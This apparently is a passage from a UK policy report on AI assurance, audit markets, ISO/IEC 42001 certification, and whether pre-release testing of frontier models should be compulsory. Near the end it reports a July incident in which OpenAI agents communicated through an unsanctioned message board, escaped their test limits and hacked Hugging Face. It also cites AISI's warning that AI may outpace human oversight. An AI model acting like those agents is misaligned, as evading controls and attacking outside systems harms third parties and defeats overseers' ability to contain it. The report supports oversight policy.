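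The shop should also separate a developer's measurements from the conclusions it draws. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A deployer normally sees only the developer's interpretation of the evidence, even though another careful reader can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed.

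### What to ask for in the contract

The shop could ask its supplier for:

- a fixed, dated version of the model, with 60 days' notice before the supplier withdraws it;
- access to the new version during those 60 days;
- notice of changes to safeguards and built-in instructions, as well as to the model;
- a deadline, in hours, for reporting security incidents and serious faults;
- logs that the shop may show to regulators and auditors;
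- the test results behind any claim the shop relied on.

A promise that the system will answer at least 97 per cent of an attached set of 1,000 questions correctly is much easier to check than a promise that it is "safe", which is hard to enforce. Neither promise transfers the shop's legal duties to the supplier, although either may help the shop recover its losses.

A small shop will probably have to accept a large developer's standard terms. It can still choose a service that offers dated versions, or buy through a reseller that agrees to give notice. If it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it decides when the version changes but has to do its own monitoring and security work.

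### Testing again after an update

Suppose the assistant answers 98 per cent of questions correctly, and the supplier replaces the model. A fall to 96 per cent sounds small but would double the number of wrong answers. The number of test questions needed for each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) ÷ (0.98 − 0.96)²

*n* ≈ 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the two versions were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference one time in 20. The 0.842 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. The second bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance. The last part is the square of the fall, so small falls take many more questions to detect. Finding a drop from 98 to 97 per cent would take about 3,800 questions per version. With only 200,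 the shop would miss the drop to 96 per cent nearly four times in five.

If 1,140 is too many, the shop has several alternatives:

- **Ask both versions the same questions.** Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong then matter. If the new version breaks 3 per cent of the answers and fixes 1 per cent, about 780 questions are enough.
- **Look for a larger fall.** Detecting a drop from 98 to 94 per cent takes about 370 questions per version, but the shop has to accept that it may miss a smaller one.
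- **Test the dangerous questions separately.** The shop could list 60 questions where a wrong answer might injure someone, such as what to do about a smell of gas, and reject the update if any answer is unsafe. Sixty passes would still not prove that such errors are very rare.
- **Release the update gradually.** The shop could send 5 per cent of conversations to the new version first. This limits the harm from a bad update, but staff still have to find the errors.

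A marking program makes large tests cheaper, but staff should check a sample of its marks. If the program wrongly fails 3 per cent of good answers, staff could miss a two-point fall in the test score.

The shop should repeat the test when anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it reads. A short monthly test is also sensible, because suppliers can change a model without changing its name.

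### What each kind of assurance can support

AI assurance means measuring and checking an AI system, and reporting the results so that others can judge whether to trust the system. Suppliers use the term for very different kinds of work.

| Kind | What the assessor does | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Works out whom the system could affect, and how | A decision on whether to go ahead, and with what safeguards | Whether the safeguards work |
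| Bias audit | Compares results between groups | A claim about those groups, on that measure | Other groups and measures, and whether a gap is lawful |
| Performance test | Runs the system on a set of cases | An error rate under the test conditions | How it does on unfamiliar cases |
| Conformity check | Compares a product or process with written requirements | A claim that it met those requirements on that date | Whether the requirements are strict enough |
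| Certification | Confirms, as an outside body, that a person, process, organisation or product meets a standard | Reliance by buyers who cannot repeat the check | Anything that the certificate does not name |

Some forms of assurance are legally required in particular settings, such as a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or an approved body's certificate for a higher-risk medical device. The rest are voluntary. A buyer should first write down the claim it needs to rely on, then ask for the kind of assurance that supports it. An impact assessment, for example, will not measure how often a shop's AI assistant gives wrong answers.

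### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate a supplier is most likely to offer is for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023 for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. UKAS is the national accreditation body, which checks the organisations that issue certificates.

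A certification body audits the supplier against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS assesses the certification body against a general standard for such bodies and against ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for auditing AI management systems. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, ISO/IEC 42006 covers skills, independence and confidentiality, and one person is unlikely to have all the necessary skills. BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was the first body UKAS had accredited for this work. According to UKAS, six others were close to completing the process that September, and 12 more were applying.

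None of these checks shows that a particular product is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a supplier to assess its risks and act on them, but the supplier decides how much risk to accept. One supplier might release an assistant only if it gives dangerous advice in at most one in 10,000 answers, while another might accept one in 500. Both could hold a certificate if they had recorded their limits, put someone in charge and followed their own procedures.

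Official and trade publications sometimes blur this distinction. UKAS described the standard as "ensuring that systems are safe" in its news item on BSI's accreditation, but no management standard can do that. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) described certification as independent assurance about manufacturers' "AI systems".

The certificate is still useful, because a certified supplier should have someone responsible for updates and complaints, and the records needed to answer the shop's questions. The shop should check that the certificate covers the part of the company that makes the assistant, and that UKAS or an equivalent foreign body has accredited the certifier.

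### The government's roadmap

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, is a policy paper that sets out a plan to improve the market for outside checks. It places no duties on suppliers or deployers. It valued the UK's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. It projected that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down, which would take growth of about 30 per cent a year for 11 years. These figures make independent auditing look bigger than it is, because third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market. The paper also gives a much lower estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms.

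The roadmap names four obstacles:

- **Quality.** Buyers cannot easily tell good services from bad ones. The paper cites research suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.
- **Skills.** Auditors need to understand machine learning, law and the sector they work in. Firms mostly train their own staff, because the available courses are expensive or not practical enough.
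- **Access to information.** Companies withhold material because it is confidential, or because they do not know what an auditor needs.
- **Innovation.** Funding is scarce, and auditors have few opportunities to develop new methods with AI developers.

Officials considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. They chose to start with professional standards. They argued that certifying processes would be slow and expensive, and could wrongly suggest that best practice is agreed. Approval under one cyber security scheme took an average of six months to a year. Accreditation of firms would require technical standards, and few exist so far. The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products.

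Registering auditors first makes sense while methods are changing quickly, because a skilled auditor can adopt a better test without waiting for a new certificate. But it does little for the appliance shop in the short term, because even a competent and honest registered auditor may lack an agreed test for the assistant, or the access to run it.

### Progress since 2025

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the consortium that is to build the profession. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium, whose members include UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). In its first year it is due to produce a skills framework, guidance on what information auditors need, and a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process. techUK's *One year on* (2026) described this work as still under way in September 2026.

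Certification of individuals has moved faster. The roadmap reported that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. On 18 August 2026, PECB became the first body accredited by UKAS to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). Like the standard, these certificates concern management systems rather than product testing.

The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. In January 2026, NPL announced that it would lead a Centre for AI Measurement to meet the fund's objectives. The centre is to develop repeatable ways of testing AI systems and help companies try out new assurance tools, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. DSIT awarded the centre's contract directly, for four years from April 2026 and £10.5 million before VAT, according to Find a Tender (2026), the government's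 procurement website.

ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of that money, little will be left for other applicants unless the centre passes some of it on. Under the roadmap, the first round of applications was due in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

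### AI verification

On 12 October 2026 the government promised to support AI verification, which the Cabinet Office describes as helping to check claims about how AI systems have been developed, tested and assessed. It said details would follow "in the coming months".

Verification is narrower than assurance. An auditor might judge whether the shop's assistant is good enough, while a verifier checks whether a particular statement about it is true. For example, the supplier may say that the model answering customers is the one that outside experts tested. The experts could record a digital fingerprint of the model, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. The supplier would then have to prove that its servers are running a model with the same fingerprint.

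Proving which model is running is the difficult part, because a dishonest supplier could send the right fingerprint while running a different one. Preventing this requires hardware that the supplier cannot secretly reprogram. A fingerprint of the weights would also not reveal a change to the assistant's instructions or tools. Even a perfect match would show only that the experts tested this model, and their tests might have been poor.

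The Prime Minister has since proposed wider checks. On 30 November he called for international agreement on four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He told MPs that these experts could be "embedded within the AI labs" (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Neither proposal gives a deployer any new right to information.

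### When the supplier pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on the supplier's money has a reason to be lenient. If a small audit firm has five clients that pay the same amount, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. The supplier may also commission several audits and publish only the most favourable, so the shop should ask whether there were other audits and whether the auditor was free to publish its findings.

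Customers could instead choose and pay the auditor together. Forty retailers with the same assistant could share a £60,000 audit for £1,500 each, although the supplier would still have to cooperate. Insurers could also demand good audits, since they lose money when a bad system leads to claims, but they have less reason to care about harm that nobody claims for. techUK says insurers already consider assurance when deciding on cover.

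Even an unpaid auditor may depend on the company it audits. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They took no payment but received free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

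The commercial concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of METR's reasoning. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Every audit contract should include this right, because otherwise readers cannot tell a complete report from a heavily edited one.

### Poor access and few agreed measures

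An audit report should state what the auditor had access to. An auditor who read only the supplier's documents can confirm that the supplier has a testing policy. An auditor with access to the assistant can measure its error rate on test questions, but needs the logs to find out how often it makes errors in real use. An auditor can find some security faults only by inspecting the system's inner workings.

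The UK government suggests guidelines for sharing information and technical methods for protecting it. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where an outsider can test a model without the developer disclosing confidential information. Enclaves help auditors who cannot get access, but they would not have solved METR's problem, which was the limit on what it could publish.

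Without agreed measures, even honest reports are hard to compare. Suppose two suppliers each test an assistant on the same 1,000 questions. The first assistant declines 300, answers 693 correctly and gets 7 wrong. Its supplier counts only the answered questions and advertises 99 per cent accuracy. The second answers every question and gets 950 right, so its supplier advertises 95 per cent. The first is safer for questions about gas leaks because it gives fewer wrong answers, but it is less useful than the second for questions about opening hours because it declines so many.

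NPL's centre should eventually help with this. National institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, completed their first joint guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until common measures exist, the shop can give all suppliers the same questions and marking rules and require them to report correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

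### Whether AISI should work with more than the frontier laboratories

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI should help build this market. They point out that AISI's voluntary access to new models is fragile. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI therefore needs work that does not depend on early access.

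One proposal would make AISI's free testing software, Inspect, the industry standard, which would lower costs for new audit firms. AISI would also help government buyers set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS could certify the firms that meet them. Government contracts would give those firms steady customers, and certification would help them win private work.

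The proposal would use AISI's experience where buyers lack it, and AISI, as a public body, has no need to please suppliers. But testing frontier models already requires the same scarce specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that AISI must not overstretch its staff and that ministers would have to widen its remit. The proposal would also have firms approved sooner, although the market was too immature for this according to the roadmap. If every auditor used the same software and tests, they might all miss the same faults.

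AISI could start with one essential service, such as electricity networks, where a failure would be serious and officials could define the required tests fairly precisely. NPL's centre could then develop measures for ordinary commercial systems. The appliance shop would gain little at first, but its supplier might later hire auditors who had learned the work on those contracts.

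## Whether testing before release should be compulsory

AISI can test a frontier model before release only if the developer agrees, and no UK law makes the developer run tests of its own. Campaigners and MPs want testing to become compulsory, but they do not all want the same law. A law could make developers test their models and publish the results. It could also give a government body the right to test them, or forbid a release until an official has approved it. Publishing results would be a small burden on a developer, whereas waiting for approval could keep a product off the British market for months, so an argument for one of these requirements may not justify another.

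### The bill that ministers promised

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, ministers committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and did not list an AI bill.

That November, Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, said the plan would turn developers' voluntary commitments on testing into legal duties and make AISI an independent body at arm's length from ministers. A consultation was due first, but ministers kept postponing it. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. The bill was no longer in the government's programme by the King's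 Speech of May 2026.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a bill on AI safety alone, as the first part of wider action. The bill would make AISI independent but not a regulator.

Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the UK had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in the UK. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan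 were right about training in Britain, copyright law would not establish whether a model trained in California was safe for a British hospital to use.

### The business committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, makes the fullest parliamentary case for legislation and lists ten gaps in the UK's framework. The last column below suggests one way to close each gap and does not summarise the committee's recommendations.

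| Gap | Position in late 2026 | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|
| I. No definition of acceptable harm | Each developer sets its own thresholds | Measurable limits that apply to every developer |
| II. No legal right of access to models | AISI relies on agreements | Access for official testers by a fixed date |
| III. No independent check of safety claims | Developers choose their auditors | Approved auditors who are free to publish |
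| IV. Weak controls on training and internal use | No general rule | A risk assessment before staff use a powerful new model |
| V. No safety evidence before release | Voluntary frameworks and reports | A safety case that the developer files before launch |
| VI. No compulsory incident reports | Some duties, mainly for essential services | Reports of serious incidents within a fixed time |
| VII. No power to restrict or halt a release | AISI can only advise | A power to suspend, with a right of appeal |
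| VIII. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No special rule for open weights | A stricter test before a developer publishes weights |
| IX. Weak liability and redress | Contract, negligence and sector laws | Developer liability for faults a deployer could not find |
| X. Weak protection for whistleblowers | General employment law | An official body that can receive warnings |

Three of these gaps matter most for testing before release: access, evidence and the power to halt. Closing only one would achieve little. If AISI had a right of access but nobody could halt a release, a model could still be launched after AISI found a serious danger in it. A minister who halted a release without evidence would probably lose in court.

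All three also depend on closing the first gap, because a regulator cannot fail a model until someone has set the standard it must meet. Setting that standard will be difficult. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

Even a precise pass mark produces errors. Suppose the law banned any model that succeeds at a simulated cyber attack more than 10 per cent of the time, and inspectors gave each model ten attempts and failed it if it succeeded more than once. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10 per cent would be lawful but would fail 26 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 30 per cent would pass 15 per cent of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors, and money would not be the main obstacle, since a long run with an earlier model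 cost about $85. But a developer that could not launch a model because it succeeded in three of ten attempts would still have good reason to challenge the result.

A power to halt a model also works only while somebody controls it. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. But Chinese companies produce many open-weight models, and the committee accepts that most leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction.

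Some peers also want ministers to have emergency shutdown powers. In the Lords debate of June 2026, one peer contrasted the government's readiness to legislate on cyber security with its hesitation over AI safety, according to Parallel Parliament. A shutdown order could stop a system in a British data centre or make British companies disconnect from a foreign one, but it could not stop an agent running on a server abroad. Before turning a system off, ministers would also need to know which hospitals and power companies relied on it.

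The committee thought one law would not be enough and set out five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm would resemble British workplace safety law, which leaves employers to work out the precautions. It would adapt to new models better than a fixed list of tests. But developers would find out whether they had done enough only when something went wrong, whereas testing before release is meant to show this earlier.

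The committee also argued that regulation would help growth, because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy. That figure measures the possible benefit of AI, not of regulating it, and the committee's argument holds only if lack of trust is what keeps businesses from using AI. The government normally has two months to reply to such a report.

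### AISI's letter and the four principles

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026, and the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) became public the next day. They told him there was no known method "for ensuring that an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend" (reported in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

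Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs. According to the transcript that Byrne published, the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. One reason is that companies now use AI to build their next models. The letter reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. This figure shows that OpenAI uses agents heavily, but it doesn't measure how much good research they did.

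The letter's warning complicates the case for compulsory tests. If nobody can ensure that a model behaves as intended, a law requiring proof of safety would effectively ban the most capable models. Requiring only tests would help the government learn which models were dangerous, but a pass would not show that a model was safe. Parliament would have to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which, on AISI's account, will happen often.

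AI that helps to build other AI also does so inside the company, before any release, so a test in the week before launch would come too late to address that danger. A law that addressed the letter's concerns would require companies to assess a powerful new model before staff use it, as well as before customers can buy it.

On 30 November Burnham proposed four principles to the Commons Liaison Committee. The Prime Minister's Office calls them guardrails:

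- control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- transparency: developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent verification: outside experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI for good: developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the UK takes over the presidency. Burnham has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. These measures are government policy and do not bind developers.

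Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the UK can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the US and China to take part. Both are members, which makes the G20 a good forum for this. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot fine a company. Each country would have to pass its own law or rely on promises like those made at Seoul, so even if the G20 reached an agreement, Parliament would still have to decide whether to make testing compulsory.

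### What developers already owe in the EU, California and New York

Large developers already have legal duties in other places where they do business.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Start | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the most powerful models, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework |
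| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Official approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

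The EU's law is the strictest of the three because it requires developers to test their models, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules. California mainly requires developers to publish their practices and follow them. None of the three makes a developer wait for an official test before launch, so a British approval scheme would go further than any of them. A British duty to test and report would mostly require what large developers already do.

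If developers had to let the government test every new model, it would also need more testers. AISI tested just over 30 models between November 2023 and June 2026, or about 12 a year. If ten developers each released four new versions a year, AISI would have 40 to test, more than three times as many. November's Budget put another £500 million towards several purposes, including testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but money alone would not quickly provide enough specialists.

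### Jonathan Reynolds's case against a national law

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. Constantin (2026) reported his reasons in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The UK relies on models from abroad, and he fears that if it legislated, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials add that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems, which it needs to assess their risks. Reynolds also said that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules.

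Parliament would still have companies to regulate even though the UK depends on foreign models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It already does this for cars and medical devices, many of which come from abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have London offices, which would make it easier to enforce a fine against them. Reynolds's objection is stronger for open-weight models. A British company can download one without its developer selling anything in Britain, and the law would then reach only the company that uses it.

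Whether a duty would drive developers away depends on how much it requires of them. A company that has already written a report for California could send it to the UK government with little extra work. A 30-day wait for approval would be a much greater burden. If a developer released a new version every 90 days, its British customers would be one version behind for a third of the time, unless officials ran their tests alongside the developer's own final checks.

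The size of the market also affects whether developers will accept a law. The EU has more than six times as many people as the UK, so developers have more to lose by staying away. California's economy is not much larger than the UK's, but many of the leading companies have their headquarters there and cannot easily leave. A law that developers accept in the EU or California might therefore still put them off the UK. On the other hand, Burnham told MPs that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed. A company that says this in private would find it awkward to leave because of a modest law.

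Access is also uncertain without a law, as shown by the 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe. That interruption partly supports Reynolds, because it shows that the US government can cut off access and might do so again if it disliked a British law.

Suppose nine of ten leading developers give AISI early access voluntarily. A legal duty might add the tenth, but if two of the ten then left the British market, AISI would have eight models to test instead of nine. On these figures, the duty increases access only if no developer leaves. The case for a duty is stronger if the developer refusing access has the most dangerous model, or if more developers would soon stop cooperating anyway.

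Officials are right that AISI learns most about a new model through early access. But Reynolds's argument combines access to use a model with access to test it before release, and the UK could lose one without the other. If a developer stopped selling in Britain, AISI might still test the model with its American counterpart, although British hospitals could not use it. If the developer kept selling but stopped cooperating, AISI would have to wait until launch to test the model, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

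Parliament could reduce the danger to AISI by giving any new powers to a different body, which is close to what the Tony Blair Institute recommends. Developers might still hesitate to share results that the regulator could use against them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as carefully balancing its links with the companies against louder calls for regulation.

The best argument for caution about compulsory testing is that a model can harm Britain even if nobody sells it there. If a developer withdrew its model from Britain, an attacker abroad could still use it against a British hospital, while the hospital's security staff could not use it to look for weaknesses. This is a strong reason not to pass a law so strict that a major developer would leave, but a much weaker reason to reject a duty that developers already meet elsewhere.

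Access also gives the government knowledge but no control over releases, even for systems like the two from OpenAI that, as Constantin notes, broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan has said testing is not enough and countries must build up their defences. Better defences would help against models that no British law can reach, but they take time to build, and early warning from tests gives defenders that time.

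Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with what other senior figures have said. In the same week, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, and the Prime Minister's third principle would let independent experts check developers' work. Ministers can make these statements consistent by seeking an international agreement first, but they have not said what they would do if the G20 failed to reach one.

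### What the figures on delayed releases can show

The best-known evidence for Reynolds's fear comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose figures put the share of releases delayed or withheld at 7 per cent in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. These are releases that reached American customers but came later, or never, to customers elsewhere.

If Britain, which has no AI law, is a fair comparison for the EU, something other than AI law explains about 7 of the EU's 11 points, and European rules of all kinds explain at most the other 4. Those rules cover much more than safety testing, and some delays had nothing to do with testing for dangerous abilities. In 2023, for example, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU almost four months later than in Britain, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Apple held back AI features in the EU and blamed a competition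 law, the Digital Markets Act.

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so these safety rules cannot directly explain earlier delays, although some companies may have held back in anticipation.

A better test would compare the gap between the EU's and the UK's rates of delay before and after that date. If the EU's rate was 4 percentage points higher in both periods, the new duties probably made little difference. If the gap grew from 1 point to 7, the case against the duties would be much stronger. Researchers would also need to count delayed releases separately from withheld ones, since a two-week wait matters far less than never getting the model.

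The study gives Reynolds some support, because the EU did worse than the UK and heavier regulation is a plausible reason. But 89 per cent of releases reached the EU without delay, so the problem appears to be that some products arrive late, not the general loss of access he described. The study cannot show what would happen if a smaller market required official approval, because the EU does not require it.

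### Duties short of a compulsory test

Ministers could start with incident reports, which do not depend on early access. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether current reporting requirements and voluntary commitments were adequate. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The AI clause in the cyber Bill would cover some incidents, mainly those connected with essential services.

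A wider duty could require developers to send AISI a copy of every serious incident report they file in the EU, California or New York. This would cost developers little and would be very unlikely to drive them away. But AISI would learn little from these reports about a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used.

The government could also buy AI models only from developers that give AISI 30 days with each new model before release and report their incidents. Public bodies can already set conditions on what they buy, so this may not need a new Act. Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a test for one government department would also benefit private customers. But a department may need the model more than the developer needs the contract, and the developer of a free open-weight model has no contract to lose.

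Under liability rules, developers would have to pay for harm but would not be required to run particular tests. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm, and complains that the law does not target the companies that create and shape AI systems. Britain's main product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software that people use online. New EU rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026.

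However, liability works badly for the largest risks. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing £500 billion of damage, and its developer is worth £50 billion. The expected damage is £5 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only £500 million. If it cared only about money, it would spend no more than that to remove the risk. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult when the developer holds the logs.

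Better protection for whistleblowers would help outsiders learn about bad test results that a company hides. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry opened with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). UK law already protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Because developers have no legal duty to test, an employee who reveals that a company skipped its tests may have to prove a danger instead. Ministers could name an official body that AI workers can safely approach. Better protection would have the most effect at Google DeepMind, which has many researchers in London, and less at companies whose safety staff mostly work in California, which has its own protections.

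Ministers seem keener on sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision while a regulator relaxes some of the rules. In evidence that UK Parliament published, the government argued that "static forms of regulation" may not suit AI and pointed to its planned AI Growth Lab. The Regulating for Growth Bill would support such trials. A sandbox is a sensible way to find out whether a hospital can safely use a new diagnostic tool. Sandboxes do little about frontier models, because Britain has no rule on testing these models that a regulator could relax.

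Parliament could also legislate now to give official testers a right of access, but delay its start until the EU or the US adopts a similar one. This would answer Reynolds's objection to acting alone and give British negotiators a finished text to show other G20 members. If neither did, the right would never take effect, so the Act should also require ministers to explain to Parliament each year why they have not brought it into force.
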